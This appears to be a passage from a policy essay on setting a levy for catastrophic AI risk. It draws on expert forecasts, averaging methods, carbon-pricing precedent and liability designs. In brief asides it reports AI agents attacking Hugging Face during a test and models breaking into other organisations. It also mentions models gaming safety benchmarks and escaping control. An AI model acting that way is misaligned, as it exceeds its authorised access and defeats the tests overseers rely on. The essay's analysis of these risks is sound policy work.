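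The forecasts also depend on who replies. Only 10 per cent of the people invited took part in the latest edition, down from 15 per cent. Grace's *FAQ* responds to the suspicion that worried researchers are more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, and researchers who said they had thought little about the subject gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. This is good evidence against a large bias of that kind, but it can't correct for people who are missing altogether, as researchers at frontier companies probably are, since their employers now publish less.

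People who choose to attend events about the danger give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a public event at Harvard, asked almost the same question before the discussion began, gave a median of around 50 per cent.

### Four months of argument

If the gap came from missing information, discussion should narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants were 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. Over four months they made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In the tournament, a catastrophe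 meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived.

| Median chance that AI causes it | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* also gives the figures for 2100, which differ by a factor of six to eight. The figures for 2030 differ by a factor of 35. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

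The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes what the institute then tried with a smaller group. It asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, and neither moved much towards the other. They expected the best of their questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the worried group 40. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

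Neither group is clearly the more reliable. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. Both groups have since proved to have underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' tiny figure for 2030, though accuracy about how fast AI improves does not guarantee accuracy about whether it kills people.

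The institute's current project is a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. For one question, panel members predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, but the report presented their answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves. The institute corrected this after a reader objected, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

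In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
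| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger is therefore disagreement about how fast AI will advance, which the next few years will settle.

Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031. But at $10 million a life, 50 deaths amount to $500 million of harm, a two-hundredth of the $100 billion threshold, so a regulator can't work out from the forecast what size of harm to charge for.

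*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by a group at MIT, produced far higher estimates. It surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85 per cent, but they overlap, so the implied chance is lower. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study's definition of catastrophe also included civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as well as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. Even so, it is hard to believe that the two panels expected the same future.

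### One developer, one year

Setting a levy requires an estimate of the risk that one developer adds in one year, but nearly all the surveys cover the total danger from all AI over decades. The table crudely converts some of the forecasts by spreading each evenly over its period and dividing it equally among five developers.

| Forecast | Whole industry, per year | One of five developers, per year |
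|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: 2.1% catastrophe by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| Experts in 2022: 12% catastrophe by 2100 | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Expert panel in 2026, slow progress: 0.08% catastrophe by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Expert panel in 2026, rapid progress: 1% catastrophe by 2030 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Hubinger: over 10% extinction within a decade | over 1% | over 0.2% |

The division by five is the weakest step. If one developer closed and its customers and researchers moved to the other four, the total risk might hardly fall, which would mean that developer adds much less than a fifth of it. If that developer were the only careless one, it would add much more than a fifth.

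One study comes closer to measuring how much risk AI adds. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the median forecast of 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI had reached certain milestones. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths amount to $1 trillion of harm, so the 1.2-point increase from AI would add $12 billion of expected harm a year, or $2.4 billion for each of five developers.

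### Two averages, nearly ninefold apart

Suppose four experts estimate how much one developer adds each year to the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and each answer is ten times the last. Suppose too that 94 per cent of the harm stays outside the developer, as it would on the earlier figures if the chance of being held liable were 30 per cent. (With a 50 per cent chance, every levy below would fall by about 4 per cent.)

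| Added risk per year | Levy per year |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | $9.4 million |
| 0.01% | $94 million |
| 0.1% | $940 million |
| 1% | $9.4 billion |
| Geometric mean of the four: 0.032% | $297 million |
| Arithmetic mean of the four: 0.28% | $2.6 billion |

The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude, so it falls halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent on a scale of tenfold steps. The arithmetic mean is near the top of that scale because the most worried expert's estimate makes up 90 per cent of the sum. The choice of mean changes the levy almost ninefold, even though the estimates, the harm and the liability rules stay the same.

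The case for the arithmetic mean is that a levy is meant to cover the external harm. If a regulator has no reason to trust one expert above another, it can treat each as having a one-in-four chance of being right. A group of 400,000 such developers, with 100,000 at each level of risk, would cause an average of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 disasters a year. A levy of $2.6 billion on each developer would cover the external harm, while a levy of $297 million would cover about a ninth of it.

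Defenders of the geometric mean treat the four experts as measuring one quantity, with errors as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. On that view, the best guess is the average of their orders of magnitude. In tests on many questions with known answers, forecasters have also found that the geometric mean of the odds is more accurate than a plain average. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, uses a geometric rule. Three of its members put the probability of an accidental biological or chemical disaster at 10, 2 and 0.8 per cent, and the group reported 2.6 per cent, where a plain average would have given 4.3 per cent. The two rules differ by a factor of less than two for this twelvefold spread, and the gap grows as experts disagree more.

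Both averaging rules give some experts a reason to exaggerate. If the most worried expert says 10 per cent instead of 1, the arithmetic levy rises from $2.6 billion to about $24 billion. If the least worried says one in a trillion, that levy hardly changes, but the geometric one drops from $297 million to about $5 million, and an answer of zero would reduce it to zero. A developer allowed to nominate a single expert could therefore cut the geometric levy by choosing someone with a very low estimate.

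The geometric mean is too low for a levy even if, as its defenders hold, the four forecasts are readings of one quantity. The forecasts are so far apart that the true risk is still uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. The chance that the risk is higher than the geometric mean adds more to expected harm than the chance that it is lower takes away. If the experts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, accounting for this uncertainty raises the levy to about $900 million. Experts who read the same papers and go to the same conferences don't make independent errors, which would raise the levy further.

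### What a trillion dollars leaves out

The $1 trillion is itself a guess, and valuing lives can multiply it many times over. Economists usually infer the value of a life from the extra pay people accept for taking risks. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. American agencies value a life at about this much or somewhat more. People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so the same method assigns their lives a lower value, which many people find offensive in a worldwide calculation.

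If each life is valued at even $1 million, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost about $800 trillion. Using the expert panel's figures for 2030, the levy on each of five developers would be around $30 billion a year if progress were slow and over $300 billion if it were rapid. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is $68 billion a year. The larger levy would amount to a ban for most developers, and even the smaller one would come close.

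Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made a related calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than a year of the country's output per person. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income each year to eliminate it. Jones compares this with Covid, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He then allows for uncertainty about how well safety spending works, and finds that at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if people care nothing about future generations.

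The most important assumption is how much of the danger spending can remove. One per cent of output is about $860 a year for each American, or $8,600 over a decade. At $10 million a life, the spending pays for itself if it cuts each person's chance of dying by 0.086 percentage points. If that chance starts at 1 per cent, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it. Nobody knows whether today's safety research could do that with $300 billion a year, and if it couldn't, the best level of spending under Jones's method would be low.

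A levy doesn't depend on whether a developer can make its models safer, because the developer can still build fewer of them. Jones's sum is a better guide to a public research budget than to a tax rate.

### When expected harm has no limit

Some economists doubt that multiplying a probability by a harm works at all for the worst disasters. Martin Weitzman of Harvard set out the problem for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result he called the dismal theorem. The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that losses hurt more the poorer people get. Suppose welfare is −1/c, where c is what people have to live on. A fall from 100 to 50 lowers welfare by 0.01, a fall from 50 to 25 lowers it by 0.02, and a fall from 25 to 12.5 lowers it by 0.04, so each halving reduces welfare twice as much as the one before.

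The second is a fat tail, meaning that the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly. Each further halving does twice as much extra harm as the last, so if it is also half as likely, every step adds the same amount to the expected harm. Because the steps never end, the total grows without limit. A society that took this result literally would pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

Weitzman argued that such tails arise when people have little data. They must estimate the spread of outcomes as well as the average, and a short record can't rule out a true spread much wider than the one observed. A sample of four experts has the same weakness. The $900 million levy is based on the assumption that the gaps between their forecasts are a good guide to the size of their errors. If all four could be further off than that, the levy rises, limited only by the fact that a probability can't exceed 100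 per cent.

In reply, William Nordhaus of Yale argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. If the tail is a little thinner, or if the harm of destitution has some limit, the expected loss is finite. People behave as though it has a limit, since they cross roads and take risky jobs for modest gains. The theorem's reasoning would also justify unlimited spending to prevent an asteroid strike or an engineered virus, since either might end civilisation. Nobody can spend without limit on every such danger at once.

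Nordhaus is persuasive about the infinity, but Weitzman did not take it literally. He proposed capping the worst loss, using the value of life as a guide, and pointed out that the result then depends heavily on the cap. For AI, 8 billion lives at $10 million each give a cap of $80,000 trillion. If people not yet born are counted, the cap depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, and there is no agreement on that. Whoever sets the levy has to choose a cap, and that choice deserves as much public debate as the probability gets.

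### The price of a tonne of carbon

Governments have already used a disputed price for harm, the social cost of carbon, which estimates the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over its lifetime. In 2008 an American appeal court rejected the analysis behind new fuel-economy standards because officials had left out the value of cutting emissions. The officials had argued that estimates varied too widely. The court agreed that they varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

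The Obama administration began in 2010 with a social cost of carbon of about $21 a tonne. The first Trump administration used between $1 and $7. The Biden administration first used $51, and the Environmental Protection Agency raised its own figure to $190 in 2023. In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using the number unless the law required it. Most of the almost 200-fold range comes from how much each estimate discounted harm to later generations and whether it counted harm outside the United States. Despite this range, agencies used the figure in the analysis behind many rules.

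The precedent shows that a government doesn't have to use zero when estimates are disputed. It also shows how much a new president can change a number that rests on judgement. A developer facing a levy that might fall to a hundredth of its size after an election would have good reason to spend money trying to influence the election.

AI is harder to price than carbon for two reasons. First, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and inspectors can count tonnes, but nobody has a unit for the danger in an AI model. Second, the carbon dispute is largely about values, and elected politicians are entitled to settle it. Whether an AI system will escape its developer's control is a question of fact that a vote can't answer.

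### What a regulator could take from the forecasts

No survey supports a rate as precise as $1.3 billion a year. The two averages put the levy for a $1 trillion harm between a few hundred million dollars and a few billion, a range of roughly one order of magnitude. This estimate holds only if the four experts fairly represent the range of opinion, and choosing a different kind of expert can change the answer as much as choosing a different average.

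A floor for the levy is easier to defend. In the example, even the most sceptical expert's probability is above zero, and it implies a levy of $9.4 million. For Anthropic this would be a little over an hour's revenue, compared with about 14 days' revenue for a levy based on the arithmetic mean. Such a floor would not change any decision about testing a model, but it would set up a system for collecting the levy, and the rate could rise as evidence came in. A floor based on the sceptics' probability of a much larger catastrophe would be far higher, so the floor should also use a cautious estimate of the harm.

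Experts who disagree about the level of danger might still agree about which developer is more dangerous. Suppose a sceptic puts the annual risk at 0.001 per cent for developer A and 0.002 per cent for developer B, while a worried colleague says 1 and 2 per cent. Their estimates differ a thousandfold, but both would charge B twice as much as A. An error that raises or lowers all of an expert's estimates by the same factor doesn't affect the comparison. A levy that varied with the ranking would therefore reward a developer for becoming safer than its rivals even if the average rate were wrong.

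None of these surveys asked people to compare developers, so agreement among experts on how they compare is only a hope. The MIT panel gives some reason for doubt. When its members named their top three concerns among the 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists. Comparing developers might be easier, since experts could look at the same test results and incident reports, but only if the developers shared both.

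## Designing a levy when the probability is disputed: models and precedents

A regulator that has estimated the danger still has to deal with developers who think the estimate is far too high. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that is more optimistic than the regulator about harm to outsiders. The regulator knows this, but not how much more optimistic the developer is.

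### Taxing an optimist

Damages deter a developer according to its own estimate of the risk, whereas a charge before release uses the regulator's. Suppose a developer charges $50 for a model that is worth $50 to each user. The regulator expects each user's copy to do $80 of harm to outsiders, but the developer expects only $10. If the developer pays damages only after the harm happens, it expects to keep $40 a user, so it releases a product that the regulator expects to cost society a net $30 a user. A charge of $80 a user before release would make the release unprofitable, whatever the developer believes.

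Guerreiro and colleagues still find that taxes fall short, because in their model the developer can test its product on a limited group before full release. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the product is, and a more optimistic developer values the trial more. If the developer thinks its product has an 80 per cent chance of passing and the regulator thinks 40, the developer expects twice the reward from a trial. If doubling the chance of learning anything takes four times as many testers, the developer will want a group four times as large as the regulator would choose. A tax on each tester could correct this, but the right rate depends on how optimistic the developer is. If the regulator asked, every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less.

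They propose a two-stage rule instead. If the regulator thinks a product is too risky for immediate release, it caps the number of testers at the number it would choose itself. Every developer in the model wants at least that many, so they all test on exactly the capped number, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. After the tests, it approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The cap also works when developers can't pay for the harm they cause.

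Developers sometimes hold trials even when no rule requires them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group to learn about its risks before a wider release.

The regulator must still know how dangerous the product is, because the cap and the approval both depend on its estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by that estimate. If the regulator overestimates the danger, the rule keeps a good product off the market, just as an excessive levy would. Their economic model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when the AI model had no customers. A trial also helps only if the developer can recall the product. If it can't, as with an AI model that people have already downloaded, the two-stage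 rule can only permit or forbid the release.

### A price or a limit

*Prices vs. Quantities*, which Weitzman published thirty-five years before the dismal theorem, compares regulating by price, as a levy does, with regulating by limit, as a cap on testers does. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result with either. Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* explains that, under uncertainty, a price fixes what firms will spend to avoid the last unit of harm but leaves the amount of harm uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount of harm but leaves that spending uncertain. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would find the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up, so it is better to order the planes.

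The choice between a charge and a limit depends on how quickly harm increases with the activity. Suppose that developers want to make 15 large training runs in a year and that each run is worth $3 billion, though the regulator doesn't know this. If every run does $1 billion of expected harm, a charge of $1 billion a run deters only runs worth less than the harm they do, while a limit could stop worthwhile ones. Now suppose that the first ten runs do $1 billion of harm each but any further run does $100 billion, because safety research can't keep up. A limit of ten leaves society $20 billion better off. With a charge of $2 billion a run, developers would make all 15 runs and leave society $465 billion worse off, and a charge of $50 billion would stop every run.

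Under Weitzman's rule, a fixed price does better than a limit when the marginal cost of restraint rises faster than the marginal harm, and a limit does better when the marginal harm rises faster. For greenhouse gases, Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price brings several times the expected net benefit of a limit, because one more tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage as the last. If a catastrophe becomes possible once AI passes some level of ability, the expected harm would jump at that threshold, which would favour a limit.

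Disagreement about the size of the harm does not by itself favour a limit over a levy. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, lecture slides on Weitzman's model, notes that this uncertainty drops out of the comparison. The choice depends on whether the danger rises steeply, and experts might agree on that while disagreeing about how great it is.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits is unfair to taxes because it allows the state only one tax rate. In the example, the state could charge $1 billion for each of the first ten runs and $100 billion for any after that. Developers would stop at ten, as under the limit, but one with a run worth $150 billion could still go ahead, and should. A limit is in effect a crude schedule of this kind, with no charge up to the limit and an unpayable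 one beyond it. When harm is uncertain, Kaplow and Shavell would set the schedule equal to the expected harm.

This is a good answer, but it fits frontier AI imperfectly. The schedule is simplest when harm is unrelated to what restraint costs the firm. For AI the two are probably related, since the abilities that make a model profitable can also make it dangerous. Kaplow and Shavell say that a schedule would still beat a limit, though it would be harder to calculate. With several firms, each developer's charge would also depend on how many runs the others had made, which the developer would not know until the end of the year.

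### Before the harm or after it

Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in 1984 and found that the choice depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits are preferable for dangers that firms understand better than officials do, and rules for harms that are large, diffuse or untraceable. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that disagreement about the risk is a reason to regulate before harm occurs. They think the American reliance on lawsuits makes sense if developers know much more than regulators, and the European Union's testing rules make sense if the two disagree.

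Developers know more than officials about how they build their models, but they may understand the models' behaviour less well than one would expect. Anthropic, for example, took months to find out that its models had broken into other organisations.

### Charging without one agreed probability

Several designs try to make developers bear a disputed risk without waiting for experts to agree on its size.

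Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed refundable bonds for environmental damage. Before a risky activity starts, the firm deposits enough to cover a bad outcome, and the state returns the money as evidence of safety builds up. The regulator has to estimate the size of the loss and decide what counts as evidence, but doesn't need a probability. A developer that is sure its model is safe expects to get the deposit back, and to lose only the extra return it could have earned elsewhere. If a $20 billion deposit earns 4 per cent and the developer could have earned 12 per cent, that costs $1.6 billion a year, which gives the developer a strong reason to prove its model safe quickly.

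A regulator can learn little about a model's risk from ten years without a disaster. A model with a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing one will get through ten years without it 99 per cent of the time, and a model with a 1 per cent chance will do so 90 per cent of the time. A regulator who relied on such a record would therefore often return the deposit too soon. The deposit also cannot exceed what a developer can raise, so one large enough to matter would keep out small firms, including careful ones.

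Trout proposes requiring developers that train models above a certain size to buy insurance from the government, paying a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate the damage from various disasters and take the probabilities from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers.

To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it, and the method rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30 per cent of experts say a model carries a serious risk when the group had predicted 15 per cent, the experts who said so earn a bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, so an honest answer usually has the best chance of beating the prediction.

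Developers could still gain by understating the danger together. Trout would leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee, fine collusion heavily and make sure that most respondents were independent. But a developer whose own answer did not affect its fee could exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. The method also rewards sincere answers, even if they are inaccurate, and officials would still have to choose between the averages, one of which gave a levy almost nine times the other.

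Nuclear indemnity fees are a discouraging precedent. The American government set each reactor owner's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. Trout notes that an owner could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant, so it did nothing to reward careful operation.

Trout would spend the proceeds on safety research, with the government adding more to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, if five developers each gave $1 million to a study, it would receive $25 million in all, but if one developer gave $5 million, the government would add nothing. This would help fund studies that no single firm would pay for.

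**Punitive damages for near misses.** Under Gabriel Weil's proposal, a jury doesn't have to forecast how often accidents will happen, only judge the odds that one actual accident could have gone much worse. In the earlier example, the court added $800 million after an accident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. A developer with a 10 per cent chance of such an accident each year can expect to pay an average of $80 million a year in punitive damages. A levy on the $800 billion that the developer could never pay would also be $80 million a year, because the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. But a disaster with no smaller accidents before it would never trigger a payment, and developers would have a new reason to hide their near misses.

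**Shared liability.** In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and revenue. He borrows the idea from the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. In the earlier calculation for a $1 trillion disaster, courts awarded $600 billion and the developer could pay $200 billion. If its rivals had another $400 billion between them, the victims would receive the whole award. For a $10 trillion disaster, they would receive a tenth of the award.

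Friedman hopes that developers would then police one another and share their safety tools. He accepts that a firm might take less care if it expected others to pay, so by default the others would pay only after it had spent everything it had. He would allow exceptions, for instance if the firm were close to an important safety discovery. Under the default rule, he argues, rivals rather than the public pay for any remaining carelessness, which gives them more reason to watch the firm.

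They may not be able to see much, since developers guard their unreleased models closely. Friedman uses revenue and size to measure riskiness, but a disaster that turned customers against AI would cut the value of every developer at once, so their ability to pay could disappear when victims need it. The scheme also has no effect unless courts hold the first developer liable, as Friedman says.

**Risk-ranked charges.** American banks pay for deposit insurance according to formulas that combine financial and risk measures. A government could charge developers in the same way, fixing the total and splitting it among them according to relative risk. Suppose five developers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for risk and together owe $1.5 billion. The riskiest pays $500 million. If it cuts its score to 4, it pays about $430 million. Experts would have to agree only on the scores, and the legislature would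 choose the total.

But because the total is fixed, all five developers could halve their risk and still pay the same amount. The regulator could instead charge $100 million a point, which would reward general progress but would bring back the question of what a point is worth. Banks also fail often enough for officials to check which measures predict failure, but nobody can yet do that for AI catastrophes.

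| Design | What someone must estimate | What it costs a developer that thinks its model safe, before any accident |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, then approval | Expected harm per user | Lost sales, if the regulator refuses |
| Refundable bond | A large loss, and what proves safety | The cost of tying up the money |
| State insurance | Probability and size of disasters | The whole fee |
| Near-miss damages | The odds that one accident could have been far worse | Nothing |
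| Shared liability | Which developers are riskier | Nothing |
| Ranked charge | Which developers are riskier, and a total | Its share of the total |

The designs that require the least forecasting therefore do the least to restrain an optimistic developer. Near-miss damages and shared liability come due after an accident, so a developer that expects no accident will ignore them, like the one that expected to pay $10 a user. Officials who avoid estimating the probability leave the developer to act on its own estimate.

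### What to charge for

A levy also needs something to measure, and Faivre and Cen point out that it should rise with the danger and be something the developer can reduce.

Computing power is the easiest to count. Trout would adjust it for improvements in efficiency, since developers can now do more with the same chips. But a charge on all computing would also tax the computing used for safety tests, and exempting tests would tempt developers to relabel other work as testing. Faivre and Cen call size cut-offs brittle because developers can restructure to stay just below them, and Friedman warns that new designs may become dangerous at smaller sizes. A tax on every kind of training could also discourage firms from adapting another developer's model to a narrower and perhaps safer use.

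Revenue is familiar to tax collectors and hard to hide, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Under a levy on revenue, a developer that sells a harmless product to millions would pay more than one that trains something dangerous and sells nothing. Faivre and Cen see taxes on unusually high profits as a way to collect money from the largest developers, but accept that these taxes would not price any particular harm.

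Capability is a closer measure of the danger. A regulator could charge more for a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack than for one that can't. But some developers may guard their models much better than others with equally capable models, and a charge on capability alone gives none of them a reason to improve their safeguards.

A levy could be based on tested risk. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms may learn to pass the test without changing much else. Weitzman argued that a rule was more practical than a price for pollution from mines, because inspectors could hardly measure how much seeped into the ground but could easily check whether a mine had installed the right equipment. Testers may similarly be able to tell that a model fails a test, but not that it is 30 per cent more dangerous than another. If so, a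 fixed charge for each failed test would be more honest than a precise rate.

One objection to all these measures is that harm does not rise in proportion to use. The first model that can help a novice make a weapon may add much danger even with few users, whereas the fifth may add little even with hundreds of millions, because anyone who wanted the help already had it. A charge per user would put nearly the whole levy on the fifth developer. Faivre and Cen make the related point that some harm comes from training a large model at all, or from its being available without safeguards, and they would tax the developer, not the user, for such harm.

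Later models still add risk, because each is one more system that could escape or be stolen, and its safeguards may be weaker than the first model's. But there is a good case for charging a developer most when it goes beyond what any released model can do.

Such a charge would also weaken the incentive to race. In the earlier two-firm example, where the first to release kept 90 per cent of the market, both firms released early. If the market's yearly profit is 100, a fee of 18 on any early release would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Every developer would probably claim that someone else was first. A developer might also hide a new ability, so the regulator would need to test models before release instead of relying on announcements.

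### Who pays in the end

The company that pays a levy may not bear its cost. Faivre and Cen explain that this depends on how buyers and sellers respond to higher prices. A charge on each use of a model raises the cost of serving every customer, so companies would probably pass much of it on, and smaller businesses that build on the model might suffer most. If Anthropic passed on all of the $2.6 billion levy from the last section, its prices would rise by about 4 per cent. A charge on use is partly meant to raise prices, because higher prices discourage the activity that does the harm.

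A fixed fee for each training run doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer, so it falls first on investors. Some of it could reach highly paid researchers if developers had less money to bid for them. A careless developer that owes more than its rivals can't easily pass on the difference, since its customers could leave. That is a strong argument for charging developers different amounts, because the part of the levy that rewards safety would fall mainly on the people who control safety.

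Developers may also move their training runs, data centres or reported profits abroad, and Faivre and Cen warn of such "jurisdictional shopping". A country can make moving less attractive by charging any developer that sells there, wherever it trains its models, because developers can't easily move their customers. But a company that trained a dangerous model abroad and never sold it in the country would pay nothing, even though an accident could still cause harm there.

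Countries also have a reason to set the levy too low. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If a disaster's harm fell evenly on everyone and the US government counted only the harm to Americans, the $2.6 billion levy would shrink to roughly $100 million. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that a country acting alone should still choose between a price and a limit by the old rule, using its own costs and benefits. Following that rule does not ensure that the price or limit would be strict enough to protect everyone else.

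A levy set at the right rate is meant to let developers cause some harm if they pay for it. Critics who worry that developers will treat it as permission have a serious objection when the rate is too low or when no payment could make up for the loss. Faivre and Cen add that for some harms, such as discrimination, setting a price may be wrong in principle because it implies that a certain amount is acceptable. For extinction, a levy makes sense only if the regulator can also refuse permission, as in the two-stage rule. Paying the levy should not protect a developer from lawsuits. State insurance is riskier in this respect than a plain tax, because a fee that does not reflect how careful the developer is would bring back moral hazard.

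Existing proposals mostly tax AI for reasons other than safety. By July 2026, according to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wanted technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia had approved what seems to be the first American tax on the electricity data centres use. As Faivre and Cen describe them, none would charge a developer more for a more dangerous model. A tax may still be easier to pass than a safety rule, because the Senate can pass major tax bills with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most other laws need.

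Even a levy at the sceptics' floor, though too small to change what developers do, could fund better estimates of how large the levy should be. At $9.4 million a year from each of five developers, it would raise $47 million a year. By comparison, Congress set aside up to $10 million for 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on testing AI models.
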